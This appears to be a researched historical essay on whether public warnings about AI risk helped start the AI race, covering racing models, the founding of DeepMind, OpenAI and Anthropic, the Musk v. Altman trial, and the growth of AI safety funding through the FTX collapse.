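A team that knows nothing about its own ability must assume an average chance of winning, so it has a stake in its AI being safe. A team that learns it is weak will probably lose unless it skimps on safety, and the precautions it gives up matter only if it wins, which is unlikely. In the two-team example, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same as when it knew nothing, and every weaker team chooses a lower one.

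Public knowledge creates a different problem because it shows two closely matched teams how close they are, and the leader can then take almost no precautions without risking its lead. Armstrong and colleagues describe the whole effect as a special case of Bostrom's information hazard.

Their summary, that the danger grows the more teams know, slightly overstates their own results. Ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge, but when enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the second row of the table. This is because a leader who can see that it is well ahead can afford to take more care.

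### What publicity could change in the model

The most obvious risk of attention is more teams, since warnings may persuade rich people or governments that AI is worth building. In the example, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 25% to 70% even if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. That is a larger increase than information causes in any two-team case. But when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) also supports the general worry about numbers, finding that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

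Publicity could raise or lower enmity. It would presumably raise it if people came to see AI as a weapon that a hostile country might get first. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and probably no one could arrange those without telling the other side that there is a problem.

In the model, information means knowledge of how capable the teams are. A product launch or a published result reveals something about that, but a warning that AI could kill everyone does not. The teams also know from the start that skimping on safety can cause a disaster, and they weigh that risk in every choice. A real developer might never have heard of the danger, and would then have no reason to take precautions against it. A warning that convinced such a developer would make the race safer. The model leaves out this benefit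 because its teams already know about the danger.

### Limits and later models

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model was simple. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, teams have either exact knowledge or none, and they go straight to equilibrium instead of reacting to one another over time. The number of teams is also fixed in advance, so the model can show what happens if publicity attracts competitors, but not whether it will. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real developers, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and should not be read as forecasts.

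Changing the assumptions can reverse the result about information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. In their model, luck also matters, and a race is "decisive" if a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. They found public knowledge less risky than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. In their example, the Manhattan Project, the American government put speed before safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

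They also doubt that teams ever know as little as they do in the safest of the three conditions. Armstrong and colleagues had argued that this condition was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That was plausible then, but it is much less so for companies that release competing models every few months.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the best AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when that risk is low. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and there is an equilibrium in which the leading firm pauses to let safety catch up. Hiding new capabilities makes this restraint harder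 to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

This seems closer to how AI companies now compete, although it covers only two firms and assumes that both understand the risk. If it is right, openness about capabilities helps, and so would publicity that convinced firms of a real and large danger. Amodei, who attended the 2013 meeting, publicly called for this kind of pacing in September 2026.

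### Whether to talk about a race at all

Two months after the racing paper, Brian Tomasik asked whether people should discuss the subject openly. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, he argued that governments might well build AGI first and that rivalry between them would encourage recklessness, so donors should consider supporting international cooperation. A friend had warned him that if the idea spread, governments might take it more seriously and start racing sooner.

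Tomasik had some evidence that the friend was right. The philosopher David Chalmers had once discussed the risk of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent dangerous AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. This is only a conversation reported in a footnote, but these military people heard the warning before it was famous and responded as Muehlhauser and Tomasik's friend feared.

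Tomasik posted *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* on LessWrong after asking in two private conversations whether he should. In the comments, he explained that he saw more benefit than danger in discussing the idea on the forum, but would want a careful consensus before anyone took it to governments. One reader was amazed that he had publicly posted an idea while asking whether to discuss it publicly. Another wrote that "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power." A third thought that governments might overlook AI until it was too late for them to build it first, and that if so, "we should probably encourage it". That was the closest anyone in these exchanges came to recommending obscurity, and it concerned only the attention of governments.

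Tomasik was not very worried. He reasoned that films had already made the idea of super-powerful AI familiar, and that governments could hardly agree on inspections or limits for a technology they didn't understand. He thought that if they began considering it decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate before any of them had fallen far behind. He also suspected that a race between governments might be better than one among a dozen private developers, who would find it much harder to coordinate. The LessWrong version of his essay lacks the list of reasons for thinking the talk fairly safe. He kept revising the essay until February 2016, so he may have added them after the first wave of attention had begun.

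In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected an awareness campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up AI. He says that both already knew the argument and granted that publicity could quite plausibly make things worse, but that neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm or seemed especially interested in the question.

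This account is one man's memory, more than a decade old, from an essay that attacks the movement and blames it for inspiring the leading AI labs. The 2012 letters support part of it, since Muehlhauser expressed the same worry in them. Nothing from the time confirms that the leaders were indifferent, and Muehlhauser's caution about outreach in early 2013 suggests that he had thought about the matter at least a little. But neither his letters nor the October transcript contains a serious attempt to weigh the risk of a race against the benefits of being heard. Nobody in them asks whether attention might bring threats, legal demands or smear campaigns against safety researchers.

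Landau-Taylor concedes that he and the other critics had been too grandiose. They had pictured a contest with foreign projects on the scale of the Space Race, but competition for profit among American companies came first. Muehlhauser had made a similar mistake in 2012. He saw the danger in alarming governments, but he most wanted to reach talented researchers and wealthy donors, the people who could start an AI company.

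## DeepMind and OpenAI: whether warnings about AI helped found the labs

The field's leaders wanted talented researchers and wealthy donors to hear about the danger from AI. Many did, and some of them then founded or funded AI companies. Landau-Taylor argues that nobody has accelerated AI more than the people who wanted to slow it, and compares them to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal plants. If he is right, publicity created the race that the warnings were about. His evidence comes mainly from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

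### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Hassabis, a former chess champion, reached Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit and spent a year preparing for the meeting. At a party at Thiel's home, he talked about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and about how the bishop and the knight have different strengths but are worth the same. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). This was the company's first significant investment, and Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never before invested outside the United States.

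Thiel was also one of the main donors to the Singularity Institute, which wanted AI to be safe and had introduced him to DeepMind, a company that wanted to build AI. He invested about nine times as much in DeepMind as the $250,000 he gave the institute in the year to early 2011.

Landau-Taylor says that DeepMind "relied on the Rationalists for its early funding", meaning the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and he calls Jaan Tallinn a critical early investor. Tallinn has corrected a similar account, explaining that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round and that his investment fund joined the second and third rounds, ending up with about 1% of the company. That leaves Thiel as the important early link, and he was never a typical member of the community.

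Hardly anyone outside the field had heard its warnings in 2010, so a public campaign cannot explain DeepMind's funding. No record suggests that a warning persuaded Thiel, either. Hassabis won him over with chess, and Karnofsky's impression from the Summits was that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general. The institute provided an introduction, and the field's obscurity may have made it more valuable. Almost every investor thought general AI was absurd, so a founder who needed money had to find the few who didn't, and the Summit was one of the few places to look.

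Hassabis didn't get his ambition from the institute. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (tianpan.co, 2026), he has wanted all his life to build a machine that could explain why anything exists and how consciousness arises. He prepared for a year to meet one investor, so he would probably have tried others, though it is harder to say whether any of them would have funded him.

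### The warnings of 2014

Elon Musk learned part of his fear of AI from a private conversation with Hassabis. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique on LessWrong, quotes a magazine's account of Hassabis's visit to Musk's rocket factory. Musk said people needed a colony on Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind, Hassabis's company, to be closer to the technology.

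Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million. The famous warnings all came later that year. In April, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark published an article arguing that the long-run question is whether anyone can control AI at all. Russell had begun raising the subject with other AI researchers in 2013. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer, with an endorsement from Bill Gates on the back cover. In October, Musk said that "with AI, we are summoning the demon".

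Google's managers evidently did not need the warnings about AI to see DeepMind's value. Most leading AI researchers were also unmoved by them. Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, all played down the risk at the time.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, where Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on the importance of AI safety. The letter called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but not for a slowdown. Musk also funded a programme of research grants. Within the year, he and Sutskever helped found OpenAI, and Landau-Taylor names the conference as its immediate inspiration. This is plausible, since the conference brought together many of the right people, but his evidence is little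 more than the sequence of events.

### What Altman and Musk wrote to each other

The founders' private emails are better evidence. They became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies, and a forum member collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had decided the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

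A month later Altman sent Musk a plan. He wanted the laboratory to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide how to use the technology when the right course wasn't obvious. For its members, he suggested himself, Musk, Gates and two other technology billionaires. They had also discussed a public letter on regulation. Altman advised releasing it only after the laboratory was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

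Altman could hardly have reasoned this way without the warnings. People do not usually wonder whether humanity can be stopped from developing a product unless they think it might be dangerous. But he added his own beliefs that AI was inevitable and that Google was the wrong owner, which led him to treat the danger as a reason to build AI. The 2015 emails in the archive repeatedly mention Google, DeepMind and Facebook, but never Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the Puerto Rico conference.

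Other people concerned about safety had some part in the planning. Months before the launch, Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park, California, to discuss the idea. The guests included Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's president. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked on AI safety, also attended.

By November, rivalry was shaping the details. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. His draft opening promised to benefit humanity and to keep the power of AI from becoming too concentrated, but didn't mention that AI might be dangerous. Altman had meanwhile proposed a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might threaten humanity's safety.

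OpenAI launched on 11 December. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project. OpenAI, which had not yet published any research, raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, the day after the launch and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said its victory would be really bad news, because he believed it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought it probably had a more than 10% chance of creating a real "deep mind" within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to hire the best people at almost any price, work with "a high sense of urgency" and achieve something significant in six to nine months.

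### Openness as a recruiting tool

The emails show plenty of hurry, but OpenAI's early practice of publishing its research was the clearest trade-off with safety. Scott Alexander attacked the idea within a week of the launch, in an essay that the Future of Life Institute also published as *Should AI be open*. He imagined people breaking a monopoly on atomic weapons by mailing every household instructions for a homemade bomb.

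On 2 January 2016 someone whose name the archive redacts sent the essay to Musk and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Sutskever fairly summarised the objection as being that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, for the purpose of recruitment, and Musk agreed.

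The founders therefore knew the argument and accepted part of it, but kept a policy that helped them compete for staff. AI systems were weak in 2016, so publishing probably did little direct harm, though it gave other companies useful research. The exchange also shows that prominent people in the safety community opposed OpenAI's approach from the start. Musk and Altman had started from the community's warning but reached a conclusion that many of its members rejected.

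### The trial in 2026

Musk left OpenAI in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its founding purpose by turning a charity into a business, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying on his first day of testimony, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Page, a co-founder of Google, had used the word for someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had said that would be fine as long as AI survived. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* also quotes him asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering, "An open-source non-profit." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he thought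 Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI.

The emails fit Musk's fear of Google, but not this story that a single insult led to OpenAI. Altman, not Musk, proposed the laboratory. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument between Musk and Page about AI at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If Musk meant that conversation, it took place after Altman's first email and after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan. Musk and Page may have quarrelled about AI earlier, but Musk's account is too simple to establish why OpenAI was founded.

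Altman, however, testified that Musk, his co-founder, had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, his car company, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Each man had an obvious interest in making the other look greedy. We can't use the verdict to choose between their accounts, because the jury did not rule on the merits. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal.

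Documents from the case suggest that the fear of DeepMind was sincere and lasted for years. In a message archived by Tech Emails, Sutskever told Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI, Musk put the probability that it would be relevant at 0% and wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". He had no investors to impress in that message, so it would have been odd to write this if the danger had only been a sales pitch.

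### Regret and blame

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, published soon after Open Philanthropy made OpenAI a large grant, argued that DeepMind had been so far ahead that it could have stopped to check its work before doing anything dangerous. In its view, a credible competitor removed that option, whatever either company intended, and OpenAI's published research could create more competitors. This argument is close to the 2013 racing model, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

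Yudkowsky came to see OpenAI's launch as a disaster. He wrote that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered much by comparison. He blamed Musk in particular for destroying a developing spirit of cooperation among AI researchers. One forum member recalled him admitting that the main effect of his own work had been to interest people in AI and help bring about both DeepMind and OpenAI.

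Others doubted that there had been much cooperation for OpenAI to destroy, including one participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a 2021 LessWrong discussion. Elsewhere, a forum member argued that Yudkowsky was wrong to regret his influence. Without it, this person thought, finance or big technology companies with no interest in the danger would probably have built general AI, and it was better to have laboratories whose founders had at least heard the arguments.

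In a tweet on 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Yudkowsky, who didn't want the credit, with having "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". This is direct testimony from a founder about his own reasons, and it supports Landau-Taylor. But Altman was also teasing a public critic, and it suited him to say that the critic shared the responsibility. The tweet's "more than anyone else" is a poor measure of Yudkowsky's influence.

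Musk reached a similar conclusion about himself in July 2026. He told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that this and Anthropic's later split from OpenAI had accelerated AI, which he had not intended. "All roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said, according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports the same remarks. Musk's admission that he helped accelerate AI goes against his interest. His claim that all roads lead there is more convenient for him, since he now runs an AI company and the claim implies that his choices made little difference.

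### Anthropic and the work on scaling

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. Landau-Taylor says they justified the new company with ideas about AI safety from the Rationalist community. Musk says they did so because they had lost trust in Altman. Both can be true, and in either case the founders' concern about safety led to another frontier lab. Anthropic began as a safer alternative to OpenAI, much as OpenAI had begun as a safer alternative to Google.

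The charge against Anthropic's founders also covers research they did before they left OpenAI. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by the blogger henryaj, points to two examples. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Amodei and Christiano helped to invent. People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The inventors wanted a way to make AI do what people want, but the method also turned programs that only continued a text into helpful assistants that companies could sell.

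The other is the discovery of scaling laws, which show that a language model improves predictably as its developers increase its size, data and computing power. This discovery turned spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training one model from a reckless gamble into something closer to an investment. The journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, describes Amodei pressing OpenAI to train its next language model on all 10,000 of the advanced chips in a new supercomputer from Microsoft. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred a more gradual approach.

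This is a stronger argument than the one about DeepMind, because it rests on particular work that sped AI up and was done by people concerned about safety. But the research made AI more capable because it was good research, and it would have done so even if the public had never heard of it. This was the kind of leak that Yudkowsky had feared at the 2013 strategy meeting. Secrecy might have contained these results for a while, but obscurity would not have, once the researchers worked at a company that wanted to use them.

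Attention to AI risk helped bring people who worried about it into the labs. According to Landau-Taylor, leaders of the AI labs spoke and recruited at effective altruism's main conferences from 2015, with the full support of the movement's leaders, who did not start criticising the labs publicly until 2022. Young people who had come to worry about AI learned that the way to help was to work for a company building it. Some did safety research there, and others improved the models. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), the principles on which OpenAI and Anthropic were founded are giving way to an arms race for market share.

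### Would the race have happened anyway?

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had its breakthrough in 2012, two years before *Superintelligence*, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2013 Google bought the small company that Hinton had formed with AlexNet's two other creators, one of them Sutskever, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind. Google made both purchases before Musk likened developing AI to summoning a demon, so his warning did not draw the company to AI.

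The salaries in the OpenAI emails support this. In February 2016 Brockman listed what rival companies were paying. One researcher earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, and another had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from its AI laboratory. Apple was offering people $550,000. Two months later a journalist asked Musk about comments by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears of AI "hysterical". Zuckerberg rejected the warnings, but his company was still outbidding the people who believed them. If Musk's account of his argument with Page is accurate, Page was not very worried about the danger either.

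Several rich companies would therefore have competed to build AI even if Yudkowsky had written nothing. Google researchers also published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017. With that design, growing computing power and a dozen well-funded laboratories, somebody would probably have built large language models and found them useful.

But "somebody, eventually" could have meant years later. Big companies often leave their own inventions unused, and Google had not offered the public anything like ChatGPT before OpenAI released it. Researchers inside OpenAI were sceptical of Amodei's plan to scale up so quickly. henryaj argues that it isn't obvious anyone else was willing to spend millions on training such models, but admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. A few years' delay would have mattered to people who thought safety research needed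 more time.

The emails are good evidence of motive. In them, Altman and Musk told each other privately that AI was coming, that it might endanger humanity and that Google should not control it. But lawyers and OpenAI itself chose many of the documents that became public, and in May 2015 Altman was trying to win the support of Musk, who was very rich and had spent months warning about AI. Altman would have had reason to stress safety even if he cared more about something else. Musk's fear is easier to believe, because he kept expressing it when it gained him nothing.

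The available evidence cannot establish how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of OpenAI. Historians could make a similar estimate for the Soviet bomb because they knew how far Soviet scientists had got on their own. An estimate for AI would require knowing what Google would have done without a rival, and OpenAI's founders were only guessing about that. Musk's guesses were poor. He thought in 2016 that DeepMind might be close to an overwhelming breakthrough, and in 2018 that OpenAI had no chance.

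On this evidence, the warnings probably didn't start the commercial race, but they do seem to have helped found DeepMind and, through it, OpenAI, two of the most important competitors. They did this by reaching a few people with money or rare skills. The field could have that effect while almost unknown, as DeepMind's founders showed at Thiel's party four years before the public heard much about the subject.

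## Donor money, its growth and the collapse of FTX

Warnings about AI helped its developers find investors and staff, but also brought money to the people trying to make it safe. In early 2011 the Singularity Institute was spending about $500,000 a year. In 2025 donors gave the whole field about $550 million. Most of the money came from a few very rich people, which left the field vulnerable when one of them turned out to be a fraud, and gave reporters a reason to ask about the others' motives.

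### The first large donors

In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, about 20 times what the Singularity Institute had been spending in a year. Thiel seems to have made his last gift to the field that year, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, soon became the largest funder. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

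Publicity probably did little to interest these donors. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and Musk were both interested in the subject before the famous warnings of 2014. But publicity may have made the cause respectable enough for a large foundation to support openly.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a Center for Effective Altruism estimate that the field spent about $9 million in 2017. In March of that year, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year. One year's payment was larger than the estimate for the entire field, so the estimate must have left out at least part of the grant. Totals like this depend heavily on whether they include money given to a company building AI.

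### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI had asked only for help with safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a bigger partnership, in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), it made the grant more for this partnership than for anything the money would pay for.

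Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy also wanted to raise "the general profile and legitimacy" of safety work, so it was seeking attention for the field, at least among AI researchers.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum didn't matter much to OpenAI, its main benefit was an endorsement from a funder known for caring about safety. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that OpenAI had significant income from elsewhere, which supports Hoffman's point and makes it unlikely that OpenAI needed the grant to survive. Whether the deal was worth it depends on what Karnofsky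 changed as a board member, which outsiders can hardly measure.

The same page disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

### Half a billion dollars a year

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Tallinn's giving rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, mainly because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen, so the field's income depended on how its donors' investments performed as well as on public concern.

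The table shows rough estimates for the five largest funders, based on their public grant lists, announcements and job advertisements. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
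| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Smaller funders bring the totals to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both are probably somewhat too high, because funders also give to one another. The 2026 figures are partly guesswork, and Longview's is double its figure for the first six months. The figures also depend on which funds are counted. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts Coefficient Giving's grants for "navigating transformative AI" at just over $205 million since January 2024, while the $400 million in the table also includes a second, broader fund.

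Even so, the funders alone now employ about 110 people to work on AI safety, several times as many as the entire field had in 2012. Roughly 70 of the 110 work at Coefficient Giving.

Some of the new money comes from AI's commercial value. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from OpenAI's success, and Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has promised to put any returns into his philanthropy. Lab employees also own shares. If those who worry about AI give away part of their gains, the field will depend even more on the success of the companies it is supposed to watch.

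Governments have been less generous to outside researchers. Britain and the United States set up their own AI safety institutes in 2023, but American federal funding agencies have shown little interest in funding research on alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human values. Most non-profits therefore still rely on private donors.

### What the money bought

Some of the money went to universities. Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $2.6 million over three years to buy computing power for Jacob Steinhardt's lab. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, remembers when alignment seemed like something a person might try to recruit you to, like a religion. She told Transformer that it is now a "super, super hot topic" among students.

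Donors also paid for training outside universities. The best-known programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Applications have increased about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Because donors can fund places but can't supply applicants, this increase is better evidence of the effect of attention than the budgets are. However, the increase may partly reflect interest in AI as a career, since ChatGPT appeared at around the same time.

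The larger non-profits can now plan on a scale that MIRI could not in its early years. FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, received commitments of more than $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But training one frontier model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the field's whole income for the year would have paid for only one or two.

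Policy fellowships cost much less. They place people with technical knowledge in government offices that cannot afford to hire them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who completed Horizon's programme stayed in policy or public service, though Founders Pledge was arguing for donations to Horizon. Legislators need this expertise. In 2026 they introduced 1,346 bills on AI across 48 American states, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* says federal lawmakers and their staff rely on fellows and industry briefings.

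### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent effective altruist. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had already made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI and totalled $20 million, more than twice what the whole AI safety field had spent in 2017.

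The fund gave more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award to projects they knew about. Its staff checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work with students and collaborators on alignment. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of research or study, mostly in AI safety. FTX and its sister company also led an investment round in Anthropic, putting in about $500 million.

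These checks covered the recipients and missed the danger, which came from the donor. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. On the same day, the Future Fund's staff announced that they had resigned and that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers.

One doctoral student at Cambridge had to leave his programme when his grant did not arrive, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Some people who had been paid worried about clawback, the process by which American bankruptcy law lets a company reclaim certain payments from the 90 days before it filed. Some researchers were trying to return their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary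 of a Reuters report.

Large recipients were right to worry. Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, paid the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that in October 2023 FTX asked the court for a subpoena to find out about at least $6.5 million it had transferred to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the biggest. They recovered about $70 million without going to court but concluded that the smallest gifts were not worth pursuing, so many of the students who feared a demand were probably never at much risk.

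Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with their career plans, and supported organisations separately. This funding reduced the harm from FTX's collapse but made the field more dependent on its one remaining very large donor.

FTX failed because of a fraud against its customers, not because anyone attacked AI safety. Researchers were affected because they had accepted its money. The reliance on a few donors dated from the Singularity Institute's obscure years, so attention did not create it. Attention did raise the sums at stake, so more people had jobs to lose. It was also the most likely way to find more donors, but finding them has been slow. Coefficient Giving still provided nearly three-quarters of the estimated total in 2025.

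### Fellows in Congress

The scandal also gave journalists an easy way to introduce the field's funders. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* called effective altruism a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried".

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it had effectively created in 2022. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in another senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

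Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the fellows and their allies would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that they would promote licences for advanced AI, which only the richest companies could afford. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman, said the use of Horizon seemed designed to hide where the money came from.

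Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that financial gain did not motivate its funders or grantees. Both pointed out that other organisations also paid for technology fellows in Congress, which federal law allows.

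Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. But the same document said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. This suggests that Open Philanthropy hoped to attract people who agreed with it but did not require them to. Skaggs's call for full disclosure seems reasonable either way, because a senator's constituents could not easily have found out who was paying the adviser.

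The argument over licences is harder to settle because the two sides had different laws in mind. Raji described a system in which every serious developer needs a licence, which would favour companies that can afford lawyers. Levine described rules that apply only to the most powerful models, which he said would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller firms. OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to require licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked like "picking winners".

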